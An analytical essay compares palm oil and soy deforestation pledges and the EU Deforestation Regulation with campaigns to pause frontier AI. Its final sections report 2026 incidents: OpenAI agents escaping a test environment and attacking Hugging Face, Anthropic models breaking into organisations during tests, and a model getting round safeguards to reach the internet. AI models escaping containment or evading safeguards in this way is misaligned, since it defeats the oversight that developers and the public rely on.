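Growers could also expand without felling old-growth forest. Between 2001 and 2019, they planted oil palm on about 5.4 million hectares that had lost their forest by 2000, nearly twice the area where they cleared forest and planted within the same year.

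But Benedict and Heilmayr estimate that companies still held permits to develop 2.4 million hectares of intact forest for oil palm, enough for 13 years of clearing at the 2008–2012 rate. Some of it may be too remote, steep or wet to be worth planting at recent prices. If so, the shortage of forest and the fall in prices are partly the same explanation, since a higher price would make more of the remaining forest worth clearing.

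### When prices doubled again

The price of palm oil rose from $524 a tonne in 2019 to $666 in 2020 and $1,039 in 2021, which was close to the 2011 peak without adjusting for inflation. The table shows what should have happened if each explanation were the main one.

| Explanation | What should have happened | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Low prices | New planting roughly doubles, after a delay | Forest clearing reached its low in 2021; industrial planting grew by 59% in 2023, then declined |
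| Pledges | Clearing rises mainly in supply chains without pledges | In data up to 2022, exporters with and without pledges had similar deforestation per tonne |
| Permit freeze | Clearing stays low until the freeze ends in 2021, then rises | Clearing rose in 2022 and 2023, but prices had also risen |
| Peat rules | Growers stay off peat even when prices are high | Peat conversion fell sharply in 2022, then partly recovered |
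| Little forest left | Clearing rises mainly in regions with plenty of forest, such as Papua | It doubled in Papua in 2025, but had also risen in Sumatra in 2022 |

Prices alone can't explain the fall. They had nearly returned to their peak in 2021, but in 2022 companies cleared only about an eighth as much forest as in an average year from 2008 to 2012. Companies may have needed time to restart after a long pause, which would fit the rise in 2023, but clearing then levelled off at around 31,000 hectares a year. Something else was holding it down, which could have been the pledges, the peat rules, the lack of convenient forest or some mixture of these. The price rise isn't enough to tell which.

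The export figures are also a weak test of the pledges because they leave out the growing share of palm oil that stays in Indonesia. Palm oil used there or sold to China or India is linked to about twice as much deforestation per tonne as oil sold to the EU.

The pledges probably explain only a small part of the fall up to 2020. The best estimate from the comparison by mill owner is that they account for about 2% of the fall on pledged concessions, with a margin of error that extends to a little over a fifth. Their influence on growers without pledges could raise the total, but nobody has measured it. The pledges may have mattered more after 2020, when higher prices gave growers a stronger reason to clear forest. Stigler and colleagues think pledges are most likely to make a difference in such periods, but their data end before the price rise could have had much effect.

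### Papua, and the state as a planter

In 2025 oil palm companies cleared 7,333 hectares of forest in Indonesian Papua, up from 3,510 the year before and the most since 2018. Forest still covered 83% of Papua in 2019, compared with a quarter of Sumatra.

A few owners now do much of the clearing. Nusantara Atlas attributes 9,355 hectares of clearing in 2025, 30% of the national total, to companies linked to the Fangiono family. About two-thirds of that was in Papua. Only one Golden Agri-Resources concession is on its list of those that cleared more than 50 hectares, and it cleared 51. That fits the idea that the companies Greenpeace targeted have stopped most of their clearing, though they may also have had less forest left.

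The Fangiono family also owns First Resources, according to Nusantara Atlas, and First Resources sells oil certified by the Roundtable. Campaign groups complained to the Roundtable in 2021 that First Resources had not disclosed its links to the companies clearing forest. The Roundtable dismissed the allegations in 2025, ruling that First Resources had not broken its membership rules. Mongabay's *Loopholes undermine palm oil industry's antideforestation pledges* (2026) reports that palm oil from newly cleared land still enters some supply chains that companies describe as deforestation-free.

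First Borneo Group, which cleared the second-largest area of forest in 2025, has no mill in West Kalimantan and sends its fruit to other companies' mills up to 150 kilometres away. A trader that looks for deforestation only within the usual 50 kilometres of a mill could miss the group's clearing.

Most of Indonesia's recent forest loss has little to do with palm oil traders. The country lost about 433,000 hectares in 2025, up from 261,000 in 2024, according to Arab News' *Environmentalists on alert as Indonesia records highest forest loss in years* (2026). The Star's *Indonesian forest loss surges by 66% in 2025* (2026) reports Auriga's estimate that clearing inside oil palm concessions came to 37,910 hectares, less than a tenth of the total. Clearing for government food projects took more than twice as much. (Auriga uses a broader definition of forest than TheTreeMap does.)

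Government plans could bring some of that clearing back to oil palm. A state project in South Papua covers 2.32 million hectares for rice, sugarcane, oil palm and other uses, although only about 40,000 hectares had been cleared when Nusantara Atlas mapped it. The government is also becoming a large palm oil producer. In April 2026 it transferred 30,500 hectares of seized plantations to a state company, Agrinas Palma Nusantara, according to *Deforestation in Indonesia Dramatically Rose in 2025*, an article in the student newspaper The Caravel.

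The seizures could discourage illegal planting. In 2019 about 3.1 million hectares of oil palm grew illegally in the official forest zone. But a state grower could avoid pressure from foreign brands by selling within Indonesia. The country used 44% of its own palm oil in 2022, up from 32% in 2018. The US, the EU and Britain bought only 9%, nearly all of it from exporters with pledges.

The figures for 2026 will be hard to interpret. TheTreeMap estimates that 2.9 million hectares of land burned between January and October, and expects 2026 to be the worst year in its records. If a company plants oil palm in 2028 on forest that burned in 2026, TheTreeMap's yearly count won't include it, because the count covers only forest that is lost and replaced by a plantation in the same year.

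## Did law take over from voluntary pledges?

In the European Union, law is about to take over. The EU Deforestation Regulation (EUDR) bars soy, palm oil and other listed goods from the EU market if they come from land deforested after 2020. Its main duties are due to apply from 30 December 2026, two years later than first planned. In the decade before the EU adopted it, hundreds of companies promised to end deforestation by 2020 and failed.

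### Promises for 2020

The broadest promise came from the Consumer Goods Forum, an association of about 400 manufacturers and retailers. In 2010 its board resolved to mobilise resources to "help achieve zero net deforestation by 2020" (Consumer Goods Forum, 2013). This was much vaguer than the soy traders' promise, because it named nothing that a company would refuse to buy, and the word "net" meant that new trees could make up for lost forest. By 2013 more than 70% of the companies on the board that dealt in the relevant goods had public targets with dates. But the board had only 50 companies, and they had made the promise on behalf of all the other members.

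In September 2014 governments, companies and campaign groups signed the New York Declaration on Forests, another voluntary pledge, with the aim of halving the loss of natural forest by 2020 and ending it by 2030. More companies joined the Forum's pledge through the Declaration, according to Global Witness (2020).

By 2019 both promises were clearly failing. Earthsight's *New York Declaration to halve global forest loss ‘impossible’ to achieve* reports that the Declaration's own assessors called the goal of halving forest loss by 2020 impossible. Members had pledged to restore 170 million hectares of forest, 20 million more than the Declaration's goal, but had restored only 26.7 million. CDP, a non-profit that collects environmental data from companies, also called the Forum's target "impossible", according to Holder's *Consumer goods sector's 2020 deforestation goal 'impossible' to meet,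 CDP warns*. Global Canopy reached the same conclusion in *Consumer Goods Forum will not achieve deforestation goal* (2019).

Greenpeace asked 66 companies to disclose their suppliers of soy, palm oil, cattle and other goods. Most of those that replied gave partial information, and Greenpeace concluded that none could demonstrate a "meaningful effort". That conclusion was harsh, since a company can drop a bad supplier without publishing a list of the others. Other experts told Mongabay (2019) that transparency was improving and that measuring compliance needed more careful research. But the Forum's target was for deforestation rather than transparency, and nobody claimed that its members had met it.

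The Forum's managing director, Wai-Chan Chan, told Just Food that many members had made progress, but cleaning up individual supply chains wasn't enough. In September 2020 some members launched a new coalition, which environmentalists said would have to improve whole supply chains to do better (Taylor, 2020).

### From missed targets to a law

The failure gave campaigners a simple argument for legislation. A pledge covers only the companies that make it, but a law also binds their competitors. The EU had already passed a law against illegally logged timber in 2010, the year of the Forum's promise.

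In 2019 the European Commission, the EU's executive, made it a priority to reduce the land used to supply European consumers, according to EU Monitor. According to the European Panel Federation's *EUTR & FLEGT*, a public consultation drew 1.2 million responses, most of them through a campaign by environmental groups. The Commission proposed the law in November 2021, and the EU adopted it in May 2023.

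The EU deforestation law's potential effect is modest. The European Commission's *Simplification review on the Regulation (EU) 2023/1115* (2026) cites research that cattle, wood, palm oil, soy, cocoa, rubber and coffee caused about 4 million hectares of deforestation a year between 2015 and 2020. Most of these goods do not go to Europe, and the Commission expects the law to prevent 208,000 hectares of deforestation a year, about 5% of the total.

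### One shipment of soy

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1115* (2024) applies to those seven commodities and to a list of products made from them. For soy, the list includes beans, flour, meal and oil. It doesn't include chicken, so a European supermarket can import chicken raised on soy from newly cleared land.

Suppose a trader ships 35,000 tonnes of soybeans from Mato Grosso to Rotterdam in March 2027. They grew on about 10,000 hectares, some of them at Santa Rita, the invented farm from the account of the moratorium's monitoring. The trader's Dutch subsidiary will be the first company to sell the beans in the EU, so it has to prove that they comply:

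1. It collects the coordinates of every plot where the beans grew, with a full outline for plots larger than four hectares. If beans from an unknown farm got into the silo, it can't complete the list.
2. It checks that nobody turned forest on those plots into farmland after 31 December 2020. Forest means more than half a hectare of land with trees over five metres tall and a canopy covering more than 10% of the ground.
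3. It gathers evidence that the farmers obeyed Brazilian law on land rights, the environment, labour and tax, among other things.
4. It assesses the remaining risk, including forged documents and Indigenous people's claims to the land. Unless the risk is negligible, it must get more evidence or commission an audit before it sells the beans.
5. It files a due-diligence statement in an EU database, which makes it responsible for the shipment's compliance. It gives the statement's reference number to customs and keeps its evidence for five years.

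The work in step 4 depends on the country's risk class. Companies can skip most of the risk assessment for goods from low-risk countries, but the EU classes Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia as standard-risk, according to Lazurca (2026), in *30 decembrie 2026*. Only Belarus, Russia, Myanmar and North Korea are high-risk. The Commission may consider sanctions as well as deforestation, which probably explains why none of the largest exporters of soy, beef or palm oil are in the high-risk class.

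Every year, Dutch officials must check at least 3% of the companies that import soy from standard-risk countries, compared with 1% for low-risk countries and 9% for high-risk ones. Officials choose companies partly by risk, so a large soy trader should expect more attention than a small one, but most of its cargoes may still pass on paperwork alone. Officials can use satellite images and visit the farm if Brazil agrees to the visit.

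If they find a violation, they can confiscate the soy and the money made from it. Each country sets its own fines, but the maximum must be at least 4% of a company's yearly turnover in the EU. A trader with an EU turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €400 million.

### Weaker and stronger than the moratorium

Santa Rita's owner cleared 32 hectares in 2015 and 2017. The clearing put her whole farm on the moratorium's block list but was early enough to pass the EU's forest test. If she had no permit, soy from those hectares might still fail the test in step 3.

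Suppose that in 2023 she legally cleared another 10 hectares, well away from her other fields, and planted soy there. The Working Group would have ignored such a small plot. The EU bars soy from that plot, but not the rest of her crop. She can sell the 35 tonnes from the new plot to the same trader for shipment to China, provided the trader keeps them apart from the beans for Europe.

| | Soy Moratorium | EU law |
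|---|---|---|
| Cut-off date | July 2008 | 31 December 2020 |
| Land covered | Amazon biome | Forest anywhere in the world |
| Smallest clearing that counts | 25 hectares | No minimum, in forests over half a hectare |
| Soy that buyers must refuse | The whole farm's | The offending plot's |
| Sales covered | All soy that signatories bought in the biome | Only soy sold in the EU or exported from it |
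| Penalty for the buyer | Bad publicity and lost customers | Fines and confiscation |

The EU's law is weaker mainly because it gives a farmer less reason to leave forest standing. The moratorium threatened sales of her whole crop, whoever the final customer was. But the EU takes only about a fifth of the Amazon's soy, and its law affects only what she grows on newly cleared land. The law is also weaker because its cut-off date is later. All the soy the Working Group found in breach in 2020/21 grew on land cleared before that date.

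The EU's law is stronger in other ways. Traders can't withdraw from it, and a competitor can't win European customers by ignoring it. It also protects the more densely wooded parts of the Cerrado, where the soy traders had refused a moratorium. Anyone with evidence of a violation can complain to the authorities, who must report back within 30 days. If the authorities do nothing, the person who complained can go to court.

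### Two postponements

The duties were due to start in December 2024. That September, Brazil's agriculture and foreign ministers asked the Commission not to apply the law on time. Germany's chancellor and the United States had also sought a delay, and the Commission proposed a delay within weeks. Mongabay attributes it to pressure from producers, lobbyists and governments, while the Commission describes it as a response to requests for more time.

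In September 2025 the European Commission said its database couldn't handle the expected traffic. It later proposed a grace period for large and medium companies, but the Parliament and member states chose a full year's delay for everyone, according to the law firm Linklaters. *Regulation (EU) 2025/2650* (2025) gives other reasons too, including a report on Europe's declining competitiveness and trading partners' complaints that the rules were too complex.

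Legislators also used the amendment to reduce what the law requires. Only the company that first sells a product in the EU now has to file a full statement. The law no longer covers books and newspapers, and the EU justified this by their low deforestation risk, according to Lewis Silkin (2025), another law firm. Legislators also dropped planned studies on extending the law to grassland and sparser woodland, and left the subject to a general review in 2030. They argued that such studies needed evidence of how the law worked in practice, but there was none because of their own delays.

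In May 2026 the Commission decided against proposing further changes to the main text, according to the World Resources Institute's *European Commission Delivers Clear Plan to Advance EUDR Implementation* (2026). The Commission estimated that the changes since 2024 would cut companies' yearly compliance costs by about 75%. In July it removed cattle hides from the product list (Baker McKenzie, 2026), although cattle cause more than half of the deforestation linked to the seven commodities.

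### What applies from 30 December 2026

Most of the amended law's operative provisions take effect on that day, including the ban, companies' duties, official checks and the right to complain, according to the article quoted in Agencia Tributaria's *Amendments to EUDR Regulation* (2025), a notice from Spain's tax agency. The table combines the European Commission's dates with the duties described in its *Delay until December 2026 and other developments in the implementation*.

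| Who | Duty | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Large and medium companies that first sell a product in the EU | Collect coordinates, assess risk and file a statement | 30 December 2026 |
| Large and medium companies further down the chain | Keep records of suppliers and customers; large ones must also register | 30 December 2026 |
| Individuals and small companies | The duties that go with their role | 30 June 2027, or 30 December 2026 for products under the old timber law |
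| Small producers in low-risk countries who sell their own goods in the EU | File one simplified declaration | Same as for other small companies |

On 2 December, Matheson's *EU Deforestation Regulation* (2026) still gave 30 December as the regulation's start date. But Ireland's penalties, which include fines of up to €10 million or 4% of EU turnover, were only in a draft bill, so Irish companies may have duties under the regulation before the penalties become law.

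### Objections from Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia

In September 2023 these three governments and 14 others complained to the EU that the law took a one-size-fits-all approach. Brazil's ministers later called the law punitive and said it ignored national laws. A Brazilian farmer who clears forest with a permit breaks no Brazilian law but cannot sell soy grown there in the EU. Aprosoja made the same complaint about the moratorium.

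The EU can reply that it regulates only sales within its own market, and that the rule applies to European farmers too. But a ban on new clearing restricts those farmers less, because Europe cleared much of its own forest centuries ago.

Indonesia and Malaysia also say the law discriminates against palm oil and burdens small farmers. An Indonesian family with two hectares of oil palm needs to supply only one coordinate, but may have trouble proving its right to the land. Because dealers mix fruit from different smallholders, a refinery that supplies Europe may find it easier to buy only from large estates.

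The simplified declaration doesn't help such a family, because Indonesia isn't a low-risk country and the family doesn't sell directly in the EU. The law suggests that importers train small farmers and invest in them, but doesn't require it.

There is little evidence yet of how many smallholders will lose customers, since the duties haven't begun. The Commission points to new tracing systems for coffee in Ethiopia and cocoa in Ghana, and to fully traced Honduran coffee that reached the EU, some of it from smallholders. These cases show that tracing small farms is possible, but not what it costs the farmers or how many are left out. The EU's review of the effect on smallholders was due by June 2028, but the second amendment moved it to 2030.

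### Did the pledges help the law or delay it?

The case that voluntary pledges helped bring about legislation is strongest for soy. Legislators had already seen from the moratorium that a cut-off date was workable, and companies that had paid for tracing had a reason to want competitors bound by the same rule. Nestlé publicly opposed further delay to the law in 2025. But Mondelez, a chocolate maker in the Consumer Goods Forum, asked for a delay, so making a pledge didn't reliably lead a company to support the law.

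The pledges also left much of the tracing undone, especially for palm oil. The prospect of a law seems to have influenced governments more than the pledges did. By February 2026, at least 25 producer countries were running over 60 programmes linked to the law, according to a report by the environmental group Forest Trends that the Commission cites. Governments had begun these programmes before the law applied to any shipments, though the number of programmes doesn't show how much forest they save.

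Critics can argue that the pledges delayed legislation. The EU legislated on timber in 2010 but not on soy and palm oil until 2023, and for most of those years companies could point to their 2020 targets. The dates alone don't prove this, because the 2023 law was always going to meet more resistance. The timber law banned only wood that was cut illegally under local law, whereas the 2023 law also rejects crops from land that was cleared legally. Evidence that legislators held back because they trusted the pledges would be stronger.

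Under the schedule set in 2024, the EU law would have applied from 30 December 2025, six days before the governor of Mato Grosso announced that the soy traders were leaving the moratorium. The traders would still have had to trace soy for Europe and reject any from newly cleared forest. Because the EU postponed the law just as the moratorium collapsed, neither restricted the sale of soy from newly cleared Amazon land for almost all of 2026.

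## Who could campaigners press to slow frontier AI?

A few companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the strongest AI models outside China, and more than a billion people use those models. The soy trade also runs through a few companies, but those traders only had to stop buying certain farmers' crops. AI developers themselves do the work that campaigners object to, so a pause would cost them much more than the moratorium cost Cargill.

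### From a chip to a chatbot

A developer trains a frontier model by running many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Nvidia designs most of these chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. Cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google install them in data centres and rent out the computing power. The developer sells the model to businesses, which build it into their software, and to the public through chatbots such as ChatGPT.

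| AI supply chain | Closest match in soy | What they could withhold | A brand to lose? | Effect of a pause on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Makers of seed and fertiliser | Chips for training | Not much of one with the public | Fewer orders, though existing models still need chips |
| Cloud providers | Traders, as lenders to farmers | Computing and investment | Yes | Less training business, and investments in developers may lose value |
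| Developers | Farmers and traders combined | New models | Yes, especially OpenAI | Lower training costs, but slower growth |
| Business customers | McDonald's and the supermarkets | Large contracts | Often | They keep today's tools and wait for better ones |
| Consumers | Diners | Subscriptions | No | The same |

TSMC is probably the tightest bottleneck in the supply chain, because it makes both Nvidia's chips and the ones Google designs for itself. But consumers rarely choose a product because TSMC made the chip, so they have little leverage over the company, while governments have much more. *Go Mobilize*, a 2023 essay that compares AI protests with Europe's campaigns against GM food, argues that the United States controls enough of the hardware to impose a temporary halt unilaterally.

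Cloud providers have better-known brands, and they could refuse to rent out computing for training runs above a certain size. However, Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, so refusing would damage their own investments. Google also trains its own models, and Meta and xAI have their own data centres.

Business customers are the closest match to McDonald's. Suppose an insurer pays OpenAI $10 million a year for software that summarises claims. If campaigners persuade the insurer to switch to Anthropic, the same money helps to train a different frontier model. Asking OpenAI to spend the insurer's fees only on running existing models wouldn't help either, because OpenAI could pay for training out of other income. McDonald's had a similar problem with mixed soy, and solved it by getting the traders to change what they bought from all their suppliers.

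The insurer's one substitute is an older model that anyone can download, which it could run on rented computers without paying the frontier developers. That might be good enough for summarising claims, but a software company that needs the best available coding model would find it much harder to switch.

### Changing a supplier and giving up a product

Neither McDonald's nor the traders had to stop improving their main product. McDonald's could sell the same nuggets made from chickens raised on different feed, and the traders could still buy soy from old fields and converted pasture.

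*Corporate campaigns work*, a 2023 essay, argues that AI campaigners should copy animal advocates, who have persuaded many food companies to change how they treat animals. But a food company that switches to cage-free eggs pays somewhat more for one ingredient and knows roughly how much more. A developer that stops training while its rivals continue could lose most of its customers, and nobody can predict how many. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus among developers that they may need to slow down, but that none can risk doing it alone. Campaigners accept much of this, and PauseAI's *Theory of Change* lists the race between companies and countries among the reasons there is no pause yet.

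*Go Mobilize* gives three reasons why pressure on companies is unlikely to stop AI development: developers aren't working for short-term profit, people use AI for too many things to boycott it, and many models are free. The first reason is weaker now than it was in 2023. OpenAI lost $540 million in 2022, so it depended on investors far more than on customers. By August 2026 its annualized revenue was $40 billion, and losing customers would hurt it more. But investors probably still value the company mainly for what its future models might earn.

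The essay also points out that GM food offered shoppers little beyond slightly lower prices, so they gave up almost nothing by refusing it. Many people find AI useful every day. *Notes from the other existential risk*, by a climate campaigner, draws a similar contrast between AI and fossil fuels, which nobody claimed would cure cancer. The campaigner thinks AI's large benefits make restraint much harder to argue for, though AI may still be the easier problem because it has a handful of leading developers, while climate change has billions of emitters.

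### What a developer could still sell

The best reply to the objection about cost is that a pause on training stronger models would leave the existing ones on sale. *Go Mobilize* makes this argument about consumers, who could keep using the systems they have, but it also applies to developers. During a pause, OpenAI could make its current models cheaper and faster, fix their mistakes, and sell them to the many businesses that have barely begun to use AI. This would be like growing soy on old pasture. The company would also save the money it now spends on training larger models.

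It's hard to tell how much growth this would allow. OpenAI's revenue roughly doubled in the year to August 2026, but the company released several new models in that time, and the figures don't show how fast sales would have grown without them. Developers can also make an existing model considerably more capable by training it further, so the reply works only if improving a model can be clearly distinguished from building a stronger one.

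Some developers would lose more than others, depending on how the pause worked. If every company had to stop where it was, the leader would keep its lead, and the companies behind it would have good reason to refuse. If the pause banned only models above a stated level of capability, the companies behind could catch up, and the leader would lose its advantage. The soy traders had less of this problem because they all sold much the same beans.

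Each developer would therefore give up much less in a joint pause than by pausing alone, but probably still more than the soy traders gave up in 2006. Campaigners would need a stronger threat than the one that persuaded McDonald's.

### A boycott about something else

The largest consumer campaign against an AI developer so far, QuitGPT, did not ask for a pause. Left-leaning activists, some of them climate organisers, started it in late January 2026. They objected that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a political fund supporting President Trump. They also objected to US immigration authorities using an OpenAI model to screen job applicants, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*.

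By mid-February about 17,000 people had signed up on the campaign's website. It soon claimed 700,000 pledges, a number that nobody could independently verify, according to Dagens' *'GoodbyeGPT' campaign claims 700,000 users are abandoning ChatGPT*. Then OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon, just after the Trump administration fell out with Anthropic over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The campaign's count rose to 1.5 million by 2 March, according to Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (2026), and to 2.5 million within days.

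These numbers include more than cancellations. KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) reports that the 2.5 million included people who had only pledged to stop using ChatGPT or had shared news of the boycott. A commenter on *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* noticed that the website let visitors tick several boxes, only one of which was for cancelling a subscription. The newsletter *Raving Against the Machine* later wrote that over four million people had cancelled, but that figure is probably the same broad count, described as cancellations.

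ChatGPT had nearly 900 million weekly users in December 2025 and 1.2 billion by 2 November 2026, according to Sacra, a research firm that follows private companies. The boycott may have slowed this growth but didn't stop it.

QuitGPT also encouraged people to move to Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, and Claude reached the top of Apple's App Store in early March. The boycott probably helped, but so did the publicity from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Customers who switched were still using a frontier developer's products. A boycott meant to win a pause would have to cover every developer that hadn't agreed to one, which would be harder for people who use AI for work. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* points out that even leaving ChatGPT is a bigger inconvenience than changing brands of drink or shoe.

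### How many customers would have to leave?

OpenAI forecast 122 million consumer subscribers in 2026, many of them on a cheaper $8 plan, according to Muppidi in *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year*. If that forecast was about right, only one user in ten pays. A free user who leaves may even save the company money, unless it earned more from showing them advertisements than it spent answering their questions.

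The table assumes, much too generously, that everyone QuitGPT counted had cancelled a $20-a-month subscription.

| Subscribers lost | Where the number comes from | Revenue lost per year | Share of $40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17,000 | Sign-ups by mid-February | $4 million | 0.01% |
| 2.5 million | QuitGPT's claim in March | $600 million | 1.5% |
| 4 million | The later claim | $960 million | 2.4% |
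| 16.7 million | Needed for a 10% loss | $4 billion | 10% |

If everyone who cancelled was on the $8 plan, cutting OpenAI's revenue by 10% would take almost 42 million cancellations, about a third of all subscribers. Revenue was also growing by about $20 billion a year, fast enough to make up for four million cancellations in less than three weeks.

OpenAI depends less on consumers than it used to. They provided about 75% of its revenue in 2024, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI CFO says 75 per cent of its revenue comes from paying*. The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT* reports that the share was 60% at the start of 2026 and below half by August. If every consumer had cancelled that month, OpenAI's revenue from businesses would still have about matched its total revenue a year earlier.

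Businesses are therefore the better target. Losing 400 customers like the insurer would remove the same $4 billion as losing 16.7 million subscribers. Campaigners would have to persuade each company's managers, but many of those companies have brands of their own to protect. The campaign could still fail. Mighty Earth's *McDonald's urged to defend Amazon Soy Moratorium* describes campaigners appealing to McDonald's again in 2026 because it had partnered with Cargill for more than 45 years, but the traders still haven't returned to the pact.

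Revenue may not be the right test, because McDonald's and Nestlé both gave in to campaigners without any visible loss of sales. The sociologist Dana Fisher told the journalists who first reported on QuitGPT that a small wave of cancellations rarely changes a company's behaviour, but a large enough one can put real pressure on it. OpenAI might drop a contract or change its donations policy to protect its reputation, but it would be much less likely to stop training new models for that reason alone.

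### Marches outside the offices

Groups that want a pause have mostly protested against the developers. In February 2026 more than 300 people marched from OpenAI's London office to Google's and Meta's, asking the companies' chief executives to support a pause publicly. On 21 November hundreds joined a march to Downing Street organised by PauseAI's British branch, according to Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026).

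In San Francisco, 200 activists went to the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI on 22 March and asked for a mutual pause. The companies ignored them, according to Landes, in *SF Protesters Call for AI Pause*. Hundreds marched there in July, as Hunter (2026), in *Hundreds protest at Open AI, Anthropic offices in San Francisco*, reported. But on 17 September, after a summer of alarming news about AI, only about two dozen people gathered for another march, according to Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*. (Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) put the turnout at "dozens".)

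Small protests can still work. Greenpeace's soy protests in Europe were small too, and *Go Mobilize* found no anti-GM protest in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people. Those campaigns tried to win over large business customers. Friends of the Earth leafleted shoppers and pressed supermarkets to drop GM food. The British chain Iceland did so in March 1998, and Europe's other major supermarkets had followed by the spring of 1999. That June a European moratorium on new GM crops began, although several governments had already introduced bans. The AI marches went to developers' offices and government buildings, and none targeted a large business customer.

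Some campaigners are trying to build a broader movement. Irreplaceable, which climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders founded in August, organised rallies in 50 US cities and on college campuses on 20 October. About two dozen people came to the one outside OpenAI, according to KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026). Their signs included "Water For People, Not Data Centers". *Notes from the other existential risk* probably supports this approach, since it draws on climate campaigning to argue that everyday concerns persuade more people than distant catastrophes. It cites an Anthropic survey in which 64% of people worried about job losses and 27% about AI escaping human control. But a company could satisfy people worried about water by cooling its data centres differently, and keep training stronger models.

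### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) shows that 867 gave their names and 267 signed anonymously. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reported that a day later the statement had 1,224 signatures and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

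The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask for a pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party's support. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that developers wanted a neutral body to hold every company to the same rules. The statement was also easy to endorse because no company had to change anything until the US government acted.

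There is little sign that the protests produced the letter. Earlier that month, OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan's account links the letter to alarm over this attack and to fears that AI would soon design its own successors, and doesn't mention the marches. In June, before the attack, Anthropic and OpenAI had both supported the idea of a coordinated slowdown, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. The protesters had asked for something similar in March, so they may have had some influence, but nobody has shown that they did.

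Government action had more visible effects. In the two months before the letter, US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for several weeks, and officials' concerns forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The developers' own pauses later that summer followed security incidents. In September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) called the incidents "a warning shot to us all."

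Incidents can also help campaigners, as smoke from Sumatra did when it reached Singapore in 2013. But *Notes from the other existential risk* warns that a crisis rarely leads to major change unless a movement keeps up pressure after news coverage fades. The falling turnout in San Francisco suggests that the AI protesters had not yet built such a movement.

### Staff, and a more specific demand

Employees may have more influence than consumers. In 2018, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone video for the US military, and within about three months Google said it would not renew the contract. Giving up one contract was much easier for Google than giving up new models would be. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, nearly 1,000 employees of the two companies signed a letter early in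 2026 urging limits on military AI, but the letter didn't stop OpenAI's Pentagon deal.

The organisers of the September march called on staff at OpenAI and Anthropic to resign. If enough senior researchers left at once, a developer would struggle to replace them, and in a close race even a few months' delay could hurt it. But many employees own shares that could lose value in a pause. Their leverage may also shrink as AI does more of their work. Anthropic said in June that Claude was already writing most of the code added to the company's software.

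Campaigners could more realistically ask each developer to promise publicly that it will pause if its main rivals do, and to state its conditions. Such a promise commits a developer to little until its rivals make it too. Greenpeace used McDonald's old promise about rainforest beef against the company, and campaigners could do the same with the developers' endorsement of "Pacing the Frontier". They could also ask large business customers to make the promise a condition of their next contract, as Unilever did when it pushed Wilmar to adopt its palm oil policy.

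## Could AI developers define, verify and keep a pause?

By early December 2026 no two frontier developers had agreed to pause together, though OpenAI and Anthropic had each stopped some of their own work for weeks at a time. For most of its life the soy pact had a clear rule on what was banned, a monitor that both sides trusted, signatories with most of the market, and governments that tolerated it, and a joint AI pause would need all four.

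### A dropped promise and four halts

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company dropped that promise in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The promise had lasted about two and a half years, and Anthropic did not need anyone else's consent to end it.

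The halts began that summer, after the July attack on Hugging Face. About 1,200 OpenAI agents had escaped from their test environment, and hundreds of them took part in the attack, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight. The table draws on Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026), OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and reports by Anadolu Agency and the Press Trust of India.

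| Company and month | What stopped | What came before | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | "Deployment-focused" reinforcement learning on its latest models, and its largest planned run | The Hugging Face attack | Two weeks; the large run waited until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cyber tests and some riskier training | Its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests | Several weeks |
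| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | A model got round safeguards and reached the internet | No end date announced |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | No incident, according to Anthropic | At least six weeks, to January |

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated the July attack, but there is no sign that any outsider confirmed the halts, which also didn't bind competitors. Siegler (2026) noted in August that there was no formal agreement behind the apparent lull (*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*).

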